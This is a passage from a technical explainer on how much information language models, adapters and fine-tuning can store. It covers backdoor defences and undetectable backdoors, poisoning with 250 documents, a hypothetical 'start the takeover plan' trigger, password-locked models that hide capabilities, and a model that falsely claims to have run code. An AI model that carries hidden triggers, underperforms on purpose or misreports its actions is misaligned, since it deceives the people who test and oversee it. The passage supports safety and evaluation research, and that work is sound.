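In decision trees, by contrast, defence is faster than any learning method could be. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and gives the answer written at the leaf it reaches. A leaf 30 checks deep receives about one random input in a billion, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most about one in a million to leaves that deep. If a backdoor changes the tree's answer on at most one input in 2^60, the trigger must reach a leaf at least 30 checks deep in either the original tree or the backdoored one. The trigger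 is random, so it is very unlikely to reach a leaf that deep in the original, and the defender only has to check the leaf's depth to tell the two trees apart.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer. They hope similar defences will work for other classes, but logic formulas are already a difficult case. In one formula, found by Thomas Read, a backdoor changes the answer on a single input, yet every gate receives every combination of signals fairly often on random data. A defender who watches for unusual activity at individual gates will miss it. A central open problem from this work, listed in the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Information Theory and Cryptography*, is to find a natural class of functions for which efficient defence is possible but efficient learning isn't.

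All these defences examine a particular input. It is harder to search a model for backdoors before any trigger has been found. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, in a large class of deep networks, whoever trains the model can plant backdoors that nobody can detect, even with all the weights. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that testing a model's responses can't rule out hidden misbehaviour that a single harmless update would activate. In its experiments, larger models could hide more of this misbehaviour.

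### How many bits a backdoor needs

Specifying a trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 5 × log₂ 128,000, or about 85 bits. If the model already has the behaviour that the trigger sets off, as in a password-locked model, the backdoor only has to identify that behaviour. Picking one out of a million adds just 20 bits, so an ideal description of the whole backdoor takes about 100 bits.

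At the measured rates, Llama 3.1 8B has room for at least 160 million such backdoors. An uncertainty of 0.1 bits per parameter in its capacity corresponds to room for 8 million backdoors. Judging by its file size, even the 10,000-parameter model that was too small for the technical manual could hold 1,600.

A real network probably needs more bits than the ideal description, because it has to recognize the trigger in many contexts without reacting to similar phrases. But even if it used a thousand times as many, the backdoor would take up 100,000 bits, less than half the size of the manual.

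Some triggers need fewer bits. Suppose a model already has a million features, and one becomes active when a text mentions a certain year. Making that feature the trigger takes about 20 bits. Such a trigger also appears more often than five random tokens, so it's harder to defend against under the theorem on VC dimension.

Capacity can limit how much new material a model stores for a backdoor to use, such as a manual that the trigger makes it recite, but it puts almost no limit on adding a rule for using what the model has already learned.

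### The same number of documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of different sizes. At every size, 250 poisoned documents, or about 420,000 tokens, were enough to plant a simple backdoor, and 100 were too few. The larger models did not need more poisoned data, as they might have if a backdoor had to compete for a share of a model's capacity.

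| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Capacity at 2 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 1.2 billion bits |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 4 billion bits |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 14 billion bits |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 26 billion bits |

The largest model had about 22 times the capacity of the smallest, yet the same number of poisoned documents worked on both. Manoj and Blum's theorem correctly predicts that the attacker doesn't need more poisoned examples when there is more clean data. But the number it gives as sufficient is far higher, because it grows with the VC dimension, and would be in the billions for a model with 13 billion parameters.

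Gu and colleagues found that larger models can learn rarer facts, which may be one reason the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stays nearly constant as models grow. By their formula, the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact would fall by a factor of about 34 between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, more than enough to offset the 22-fold drop in the poisoned share of the training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Souly and colleagues halved or doubled the clean data at a fixed model size, the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. If a minimum frequency determined that number, it would have changed with the amount of clean data.

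Anthropic cautions that the behaviour in these tests was simple and low-stakes. It is still unclear whether the count stays constant for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and earlier work found that harmful behaviours were harder to plant.

### Whether training would remove such a small rule

Training often includes regularization, such as weight decay, which pushes a model towards simpler solutions. One alignment researcher has argued against relying on this pressure to remove a rule for misbehaving that never helps with the training data. An advanced AI system would hold an enormous number of facts and rules of thumb, and a rule such as "when you see X, start the takeover plan" would be a tiny share of the total. Regularization strong enough to remove that rule would then also remove most of the system's knowledge.

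The 100-bit estimate supports the premise about size. The conclusion is weaker, because regularization may not remove information in proportion to its share of the network. Weight decay shrinks every weight, and training counteracts this only for weights that help fit the data. Nothing counteracts it for a small rule that is never used during training, unless the rule shares weights with something that is used.

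Critics of the argument also say that training produces only the mechanisms needed to fit the training data, so an elaborate mechanism for betrayal that sits idle until deployment shouldn't appear. The reply is that the mechanism wouldn't be idle, because a system that pursues goals would use its planning ability throughout training, and only the condition for acting differently would be new. Capacity can't settle this disagreement about which behaviours training produces, since the condition would fit in any large model.

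There is some evidence that backdoors fade when further training doesn't reinforce them. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, then continued training it on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor worked almost every time at first but slowly became less reliable.

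## How much fine-tuning can add to a model

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller and more specialized set of data. A tester who can't account for everything in a model may still be able to account for what fine-tuning changed. If the tester has a copy from before the fine-tuning, they don't need to know what that copy contained. They only need to work out how much information the change can hold, and the change may be thousands of times smaller than the model.

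### How an adapter works

Most of a transformer's parameters are in weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in every table. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each matrix W, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product to W:

W′ = W + γBA

The scaling factor γ is fixed. If W is a d_out × d_in matrix, then B is d_out × r and A is r × d_in, where r is the adapter's rank. The adapter for W therefore has r × (d_in + d_out) parameters. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins.

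Some of the matrices in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. A rank-1 adapter changes all of these weights using one column of 4,096 numbers and one row of 4,096 numbers. The change to the weight in row i and column j of the matrix is γ times the i-th number in the adapter's column times the j-th number in its row. The 16.8 million changes therefore depend on only 8,192 numbers.

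The counting argument applies to the adapter's numbers as well as to a whole model. At 16 bits each, they can carry at most 131,072 bits about the fine-tuning data. The 250,000-bit technical manual won't fit unless the frozen model already contained much of it. This limit holds even if the developer merges the adapter into the weights and releases only the result. A tester who has the original model can subtract its weights from the released ones and find that, apart from rounding, the difference has rank 1.

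Developers usually adapt many matrices at once. Adapting all of them in Llama 3.1 8B at rank 1 takes about 3 million parameters, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. At 16 bits per parameter, that is 48 million bits, enough for 192 manuals of 250,000 bits each.

### Filling adapters with random strings

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much of this room an adapter can use. The team trained adapters on the same kind of 704-bit random strings that Morris and colleagues had used for whole models. Their main frozen model had 2.2 million parameters. Because it had been trained on English Wikipedia text, it needed 1,165 bits to encode an average random string. The team counted bits as stored only once an adapter had brought this number below 704.

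| Trained part | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter, 16,000 steps | Bits per parameter, 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| Rank 16, all matrices | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| Rank 5, feed-forward only | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| Rank 3, all matrices | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| Rank 8, attention only | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| Rank 1, all matrices | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

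The figure for the whole model is close to the 3.83 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured at 32-bit precision. LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Larger datasets barely raised the total an adapter stored. After 128,000 steps, the rank-16 adapter had stored 620,000 bits from a dataset of 1.4 million bits, and 653,000 from one of 5.8 million. The last doubling of training length still added 2% to 7%.

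The adapters on the feed-forward and attention matrices have almost the same number of parameters, but the feed-forward adapter stored 51% more. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model from Alibaba with half a billion parameters, it stored more than four times as much (2.27 bits per parameter against 0.53). A feed-forward adapter changes the model's internal state at a token directly, while an attention adapter can only do so through averages over earlier tokens. Part of the gap may come from the training, since the attention adapter stored nothing at a higher learning rate.

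How much an adapter stores also depends on its rank. The rank-16 adapter has 16 times as many parameters as the rank-1 adapter but stored about 23 times as much information. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, found a similar pattern in models with 8 billion parameters, where the drop in loss on memorized text followed a power law in the rank.

An adapter can store at least as much arbitrary data on a frozen model that has learned nothing as on one that has learned English. Tan and colleagues initially measured only 0.71 bits per parameter for a rank-16 adapter on a randomly initialized network, compared with 2.80 on the Wikipedia model after equally long training. The figure was low because the random network's outputs were so small that it could never give any token a probability above about 2%, whatever the adapter did, and not because the adapter needed learned features.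 When the team added a single trainable number that multiplied all the outputs, storage rose to 3.23 bits per parameter on the random network and 2.96 on the Wikipedia model. Measured capacities can therefore be misleading, since one extra parameter more than quadrupled the random network's figure.

For a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 550,000 parameters, the team measured 2.53 bits per parameter, and the figure was still rising when training stopped. The adapter therefore held

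550,000 × 2.53 ≈ 1.4 million bits

or 174 kilobytes. A model this small might need two bits per character of English instead of one. Even then, if the adapter stored text as efficiently as random tokens, it would have room for 700,000 characters, which is a full-length book. An adapter of rank 16 on a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters and could hold 80 million bits, or 320 manuals.

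These are large amounts, but they can be estimated far more precisely than the capacity of a whole model. An uncertainty of 0.1 bits per parameter amounts to 3,200 manuals in Llama 3.1 8B, but less than a quarter of one manual in the Qwen adapter.

Testing how much an adapter can reproduce may still underestimate how much it stores. A model that always outputs its most probable token is certain to reproduce a passage if every correct token has a probability above one half. Xu and colleagues found that some adapters with an average loss near zero got almost no tokens right, because one early mistake threw off everything after it. In one test, a rank-64 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 59.3% of the entries in an invented phone book. An adapter of the same size reproduced every entry when the team concentrated the training on tokens whose probability was still below one half.

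### Secrets that were never sampled

Training an adapter on random strings shows how much information it can hold. Tan and colleagues also measured how much ordinary fine-tuning stores, using two common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict answers that the developer supplies, token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. They used GRPO for reinforcement learning, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

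The task was to read a short personnel record in the prompt and answer a question about it, such as what the person's ID number was. Among the 2,000 training prompts, the team planted questions about secret codes that did not appear in the prompt, so a model could answer them only from its weights. Some secrets were random two-digit codes, which carry 6.6 bits each, and others were eight-digit numbers, which carry 26.4 bits. The team trained the same rank-4 adapter on a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B for three passes with each method.

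Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO both reached 100% accuracy on new questions about records, but only supervised fine-tuning stored any bits of the secrets. It stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60% of those in the eight-digit ones. Repetition helped, as in the biography experiments. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of an eight-digit secret that appeared once in the data and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times.

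GRPO failed because the training program uses the developer's answer only to mark the model's own attempts and never gives it to the model directly. When every attempt in a group is wrong, all the rewards are zero and equal the average, so they don't favor any attempt over another. An eight-digit secret that appeared 16 times received 384 guesses over the three passes, out of tens of millions of possible numbers, and the model never guessed one correctly. The adapter had room for millions of bits and the secrets totaled about 1,100 bits, so the failure was not due to a lack of capacity.

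The two-digit codes are a less clear case. GRPO learned much less information from the rewards than they contained. The model made 1,536 guesses at each of the most repeated codes and was right between 0 and 10 times. A perfect learner would know a code after one correct guess, but even for the code with ten correct guesses, the codelength fell by only 0.48 bits and stayed above the 6.6 bits of a random guess.

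Fine-tuning stores some details of its training data when the model already gives the right answers often. Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO both raised a model's accuracy on three-digit addition from 77% to about 94%. Compared with adapters trained on other sums, supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 extra bits about its 2,000 training examples, and GRPO stored about 57.

### One bit per episode

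The information in the training data is a second limit, because an adapter can't store more about the data than they contain. For supervised fine-tuning, Thinking Machines Lab points out that the total codelength of the answers, added up during the first pass, is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorize them. Typical datasets come to about 1 bit per token. A tester with the training records could use this bound even after full fine-tuning, when the number of trained parameters gives no useful limit.

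Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward supplies far less. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the reward. In the simplest methods, each episode changes the weights by

update = direction × advantage

The direction is the change to the weights that would make the sampled answer more likely. The advantage is a single number that measures how much better the answer scored than expected. Anyone who had the model and its answer could calculate the direction, so only the advantage carries information about how the developer assigns rewards. If the advantage can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, which is 1 bit for pass or fail.

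Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with 32 attempts at each. The rewards therefore supplied at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of parameters in a rank-1 adapter. As expected, rank-1 adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning did. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from 2025, trained on 5.3 million episodes, so its rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

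An episode graded only pass or fail supplies at most one bit, and most supply less. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel works out the amount in bits per sample. If the model gets the answer right with probability p, showing it the answer provides −log₂ p bits. Telling it only whether its attempt passed provides, on average, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

| Chance of a correct answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from pass or fail |
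|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 0.00002 |

Supervised training therefore provides the most information about answers the model would never have guessed, while reinforcement learning provides almost none about them.

Tiny adapters have not been enough in every experiment, although one team succeeded with 13 trained parameters. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), Yin, Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. Its average score rose from 40.5 to 44.9 with full fine-tuning and to 42.5 with a rank-32 adapter, but stayed at 40.5 with a rank-1 adapter. Limited capacity is an unlikely explanation, because a rank-1 adapter on a model of this size can hold about 2 million bits, probably more than the rewards supplied. The learning rate may matter more. Yin and colleagues used the same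 rate for every method in their main comparison, while Thinking Machines Lab searched for the best rate each time and found that adapters needed one ten times higher than full fine-tuning. More parameters can also make results worse. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), adapters trained by reinforcement learning performed steadily at low ranks but collapsed at high ones.

### Why so few bits can achieve so much

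The philosopher Toby Ord compares these amounts with those from pretraining, the main training on huge amounts of text, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). For most of pretraining, each token provides the model with about 3 bits of new information. A reasoning model might write over 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass-or-fail reward, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. A long software task might take a million tokens. Ord concludes that training on such rewards provides between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same amount of computation.

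Pretraining offers a model about 3 bits per token, but the model can't keep nearly that much. As a check, Ord takes a model with a trillion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, rough figures for GPT-4, and finds about 3 bits of weights per token. This assumes about 30 bits per parameter, which is closer to the space a parameter takes up in a file than to the information it can store. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could retain only 0.2 to 0.36 bits per token. That narrows pretraining's advantage over reinforcement learning with 10,000-token episodes to a few thousandfold, assuming the model retains every bit that reinforcement learning provides.

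Even so, reinforcement learning often improves a model dramatically within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten. One researcher who at first accepted Ord's reasoning later suggested that this is because most of the many bits from pretraining help predict words that have nothing to do with succeeding at the task, while the one bit from a reward concerns exactly what the developer wants. In practice, supervised training on a model's own successful answers tends to do worse than reinforcement learning, although it provides a signal on every token and should easily do better if the number of bits were what mattered.

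According to this reply, the bit count is correct but doesn't predict how much performance will improve. The reply also implies that reinforcement learning works only when the model is already a few bits away from the desired behaviour, and couldn't teach a language from scratch. Ord likewise accepts that some bits are worth more than others, and expects the shortage to limit the range of what models learn, though they could still improve deeply on the tasks developers choose.

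### New information and existing behaviour

Fine-tuning can add information that the model lacked, such as a secret code, or make something the model already does more likely. A bound on the number of bits usefully limits only the first kind of change. The second also needs information from the rewards, to identify which behaviour to favour, but this takes only about 20 bits even for a behaviour that the model shows one time in a million. The 320,000 bits from the MATH training could identify 16,000 such behaviours, so we can infer almost nothing from the bound about how much more capable the model might become.

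The one-bit bound also covers only information about the rewards. A model can pick up information from the prompts as well, because the updates depend on them too. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave a model trained by reinforcement learning only the standard opening of a conversation, and it sometimes reproduced training questions word for word. The probability of some training questions had risen from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, a gain of about 20 bits each. The team didn't compare these with similar questions left out of training, so part of the gain may reflect a general rise in the probability of such questions. But a tester can't assume that a secret written into the prompts stays out of the weights. The size of the adapter still limits the information from all sources.

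In practice, reinforcement learning seems to work largely by making existing behaviour more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the original models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Supervised training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could add new ones.

New combinations of old skills are harder to classify. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding 3 to the first digit. All three could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. After GRPO, two of the models still solved none. The third, Google's Gemma-3-1B, got 48% of its attempts right. It had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at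 least once before GRPO began, and those successes were apparently enough for GRPO to build on. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning can produce new combinations when a model has the component skills.

Supervised examples can supply the missing first successes. Qu fine-tuned another copy of Qwen3-1.7B, one of the two models that had failed, on 100 worked examples of combined operations. This raised its success rate from zero to 6%, and GRPO then raised it to 45%.

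## How few bits it takes to bring out a capability

A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters, but a much smaller update can bring out a capability. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers and brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 208 bits, less than the 700 bits needed for the table of single-digit products used in schoolbook multiplication. The update is too small to hold a method for solving word problems, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed.

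### Training 13 numbers

LoRA can't make an update this small, because even at rank 1 it trains a whole row and a whole column for each matrix. The team's method, TinyLoRA, finds the two directions in which a weight matrix W acts most strongly and trains only how to recombine them:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the two directions and stay frozen. Each P is a small matrix of fixed random numbers, so training changes only the v's. Many weight matrices can share the same v's, so the whole update can shrink to a single number that still changes weights throughout the network.

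The team used GRPO for three passes over 7,500 GSM8K problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass. The 90,000 pass-or-fail rewards supplied at most 90,000 bits, and the update could store at most 208 bits. Training a single number raised the score by about 4 points, and training 120 numbers brought it to 95%.

It is less clear how much the 13 numbers added, because the paper gives two scores for the untrained model. The score in the text is 76%, a gain of 15 points after training. The score in a table that takes its baselines from another team's work is 88.2%, a gain of only 3 or 4 points. The paper's two scores for a smaller Qwen model differ by a similar amount, so the two set-ups probably use different prompts or marking. If so, a better set-up could provide most of the 15 points without training.

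The harder tests are better evidence. For these, the team trained on 8,523 more difficult problems and got the following scores, in percent:

| Test | Untrained | 13 parameters | 196 parameters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
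| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

On average, training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%. The rise on AIME 2024 from 3.3% to 16.0% amounts to only about four more correct answers, because the test has just 30 problems.

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning with updates this small. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that in supervised training, much of a small update goes to learning the wording of the solutions, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

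Who wrote the training text may matter more than the type of signal. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained TinyLoRA updates on answers the model had written itself, while a stronger teacher model gave feedback on every token. In mathematics, this produced about 10% more reward than reinforcement learning in the same number of steps. Detailed feedback therefore works with tiny updates, at least when the model doesn't also have to imitate someone else's style.

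### Randomly chosen parameters

TinyLoRA depends on a careful choice of directions, but Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, trained parameters chosen at random. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grew, across types of task, model sizes and model families.

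At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits and 10,000 can hold at most 160,000, still less than the 250,000-bit technical manual. Choosing the parameters at random helps keep the update short, because a program can regenerate the choice from a seed. Specifying 100 particular parameters out of 8 billion would take about 2,800 bits, more than those parameters could hold.

These counts are upper limits, since a better choice of parameters might need fewer. *Bits That Count* (2026) measures the generally useful information that training adds. It reports that if a model already has a capability, a few bits in a single example can unlock much of the model's best performance.

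### The shortest program that adapts a model

Developers can also adapt a model without changing its weights, for example by writing a better prompt. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares all these methods by the length of a computer program. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that models learn most of their knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly brings it out.

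They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. The conditional version lets the program use a model's weights θ without counting them:

C(T at δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

As with Kolmogorov complexity, the team could only find upper limits on this length, by looking for short programs that reach the score. Some programs contain a prompt, some contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them when run, and others contain the weights of an adapter. The team compressed the prompts and examples by arithmetic coding with the model's own predictions, so text that the model predicts well adds little to the program's length. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, examples at medium lengths, and adapters among the longest.

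The team tested two open models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Olmo3 in 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions. Straight after pretraining, these models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about half a kilobyte, raised the larger Olmo3's score to 72.2%. Another 3,992 bits were enough to raise the smaller Olmo3's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

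A program's length depends heavily on what existing code and data it can use. With a mapping library, one line of code can draw the coast of Norway, because the library contains the coastline. The length of that line measures how much a programmer has to add to the library, not how much information the map contains. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't count the code in Python's libraries, and in the conditional version they don't count the billions of bits in the model's weights either.

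Performance depends heavily on the pretrained weights. The best program found for a randomly initialized 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 scored 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the best program found for the pretrained version of the same network.

Post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, made the programs much shorter. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, its best score was 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the results. The team reports that less than a kilobyte was often enough for high performance.

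The 6.2-gigabyte figure probably exaggerates the change. It is about the size of SmolLM3 itself at 16 bits per weight, so a program that long can replace every weight. The GSM8K training set takes up only about 30 million bits. If the replacement weights came from fine-tuning on that set, a program could include the data, repeat the training and produce the same weights with less than a thousandth of the bits. The post-training data also included the training problems for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test, so post-training may have taught some of the skills that short programs then brought out.

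### Had the models seen the test problems?

A tiny update might also work by helping a model recall answers it has memorized. In *Reasoning or Memorization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model completed any problems from a newer test. Qwen2.5-7B, which is closer to the model in the 13-parameter experiment, completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems and 33.7% of problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition.

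Wu and colleagues' comparison does not include GSM8K, so we can't use it to determine whether memorized problems contributed to the 91%, but it does allow a rough check on the harder tests. Qwen2.5-7B completed only 0.4% of the Minerva problems. On that test, updating 13 parameters provided 1.4 points of the 12.9-point improvement from full fine-tuning, while updating 196 provided 11.4. On the partly memorized AMC problems, updating 13 parameters provided 24.5 of the 32.5 points. Memorization may therefore have helped the 13-parameter update, but it is less likely to explain the success of the 196-parameter one. This evidence is only suggestive, since the tests also differ in other ways.

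Some of the improvement on these tests may come from learning a format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower when they put the problems in its official chat format. Reinforcement learning largely restored the score it had reached before training without that format. Even random rewards improved its results on MATH-500, but on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it can't have memorized, only correct rewards steadily improved them. Morris and colleagues likewise suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers.

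The most extreme results don't hold for every family of models. In the TinyLoRA experiments, Llama needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen to do equally well. Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters, and needed about 500, or 8,000 bits, to reach 85% on GSM8K. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tried the method on ten models from four families, and report that on Qwen2.5 models it keeps most of the improvement from full fine-tuning. They also replaced GRPO with a search that tries different parameter values and scores each choice on practice problems. With four or fewer parameters, this search improved the models at least as much as GRPO did.

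An update of a few thousand bits works in more cases. The short programs for Olmo3 are one example, and Donoway and colleagues saw the same pattern in several model families. Zhu and colleagues trained tiny updates for mathematics, and also for programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. The updated models reached 84% to 97% of the accuracy of models trained with ordinary adapters, and the compressed updates were on average about one fifteen-thousandth the size of those adapters.

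Zhu and colleagues also prove that such short updates can't just be memorizing their own training problems. Suppose an update takes C bits and the training set has m problems. If the team measures training accuracy over many attempts at each problem, then with 95% confidence the accuracy on new problems is lower by at most about

√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln 40) / 2m)

For 208 bits and 7,500 problems, this comes to about 10 percentage points. For a rank-1 adapter of 48 million bits, it is far above 100 points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. In all four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy of the tiny updates was higher than the original model's accuracy. But the theorem assumes that the training problems are a fresh random sample, so it can't rule out that the original model had memorized them in pretraining.

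### Capabilities hidden on purpose

Experiments with ordinary models leave some doubt about what the model could do beforehand. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by deliberately hiding capabilities. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For coding, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The team could use the password to confirm that the capability was there, then try to bring it out without the password.

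For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving competition problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that long answers carry more information, and a rough count supports this. At about 1 bit per token, a solution of several hundred tokens supplies several hundred bits, while a choice among four options supplies at most 2. The two kinds of task may therefore need a similar total number of bits.

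The demonstrations didn't have to cover everything the team had hidden. Examples from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others. When the team locked both coding and mathematics in the same model, examples of one helped with the other. This often worked even when different subjects had different passwords. Examples from subjects the team hadn't locked were much less effective.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When they came from a weaker model, performance often stayed well below the level the password unlocked, however many the team used. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it worked only if the locked model sometimes succeeded by itself. It restored most of the coding performance but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never got a right answer, so there was almost nothing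 to reward.

These locks may be easier to remove than natural ones, because the team added most of them to finished models with a little extra training. In a toy task, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though this was still a small number of examples.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a more resistant lock using circuit-breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen material. Better prompts still revealed the hidden capability on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal state, did not. Only fine-tuning brought out a hidden ability to write code. The paper therefore recommends fine-tuning whenever testers have the necessary access.

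A prompt that brings out a capability can be short and still be hard to find. A password of 100 random bits fits in a single line of text, but there are about 10³⁰ possibilities, too many to try. Fine-tuning on a good demonstration avoids this search, because the demonstration indicates how to adjust the weights. So even if hundreds of prompts fail to reveal a capability, a small update might still bring it out.

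Fine-tuning can also bring out behaviours that nobody hid on purpose. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer open model, sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but finding prompts that trigger this took a large automated search. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly trained the model on examples of such claims, adjusting only a random 5% of an adapter's parameters. This brought out 64% as much of the behaviour as training the whole adapter. The same method had no effect for angry outbursts or for recommending hard drugs, which the search hadn't found in this model. The method needs examples of the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues don't know how often it gives a wrong result.

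### What a small update can change

An update of 208 bits has room for at most seven random eight-digit numbers, but it can change how a model uses the billions of bits the model already holds. One demonstration raised a password-locked model's coding ability from that of a 1-billion-parameter model to nearly that of a 7-billion-parameter model, though the update supplied very little of that ability.

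A reviewer who finds that two versions of a model differ by only a few hundred bits can't assume that they behave alike, or that tests of the older version apply to the newer one. A difference that small can work like a short instruction, which may draw on anything the model has already learned.

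## Telling a revealed capability from a newly taught one

Suppose two models each score 5% on a set of chemistry questions, then 80% after a tester fine-tunes them on worked answers. One model had already learned the chemistry in pretraining and only had to start using it, which is called elicitation, while the other learned it from the tester's examples, which is teaching. The tester can't tell from these scores which model already knew the chemistry.

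The difference matters to a developer who is about to release a model. Someone with a little data and computing power can bring out a dangerous skill the model already has, but to teach it a new one, they must first get hold of the information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* presents training a few random parameters as a possible way to distinguish the two cases. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the bits of generally useful information that training moves from the data into the model, a number it calls the excess description length (EDL).

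### From a training curve to a number of bits

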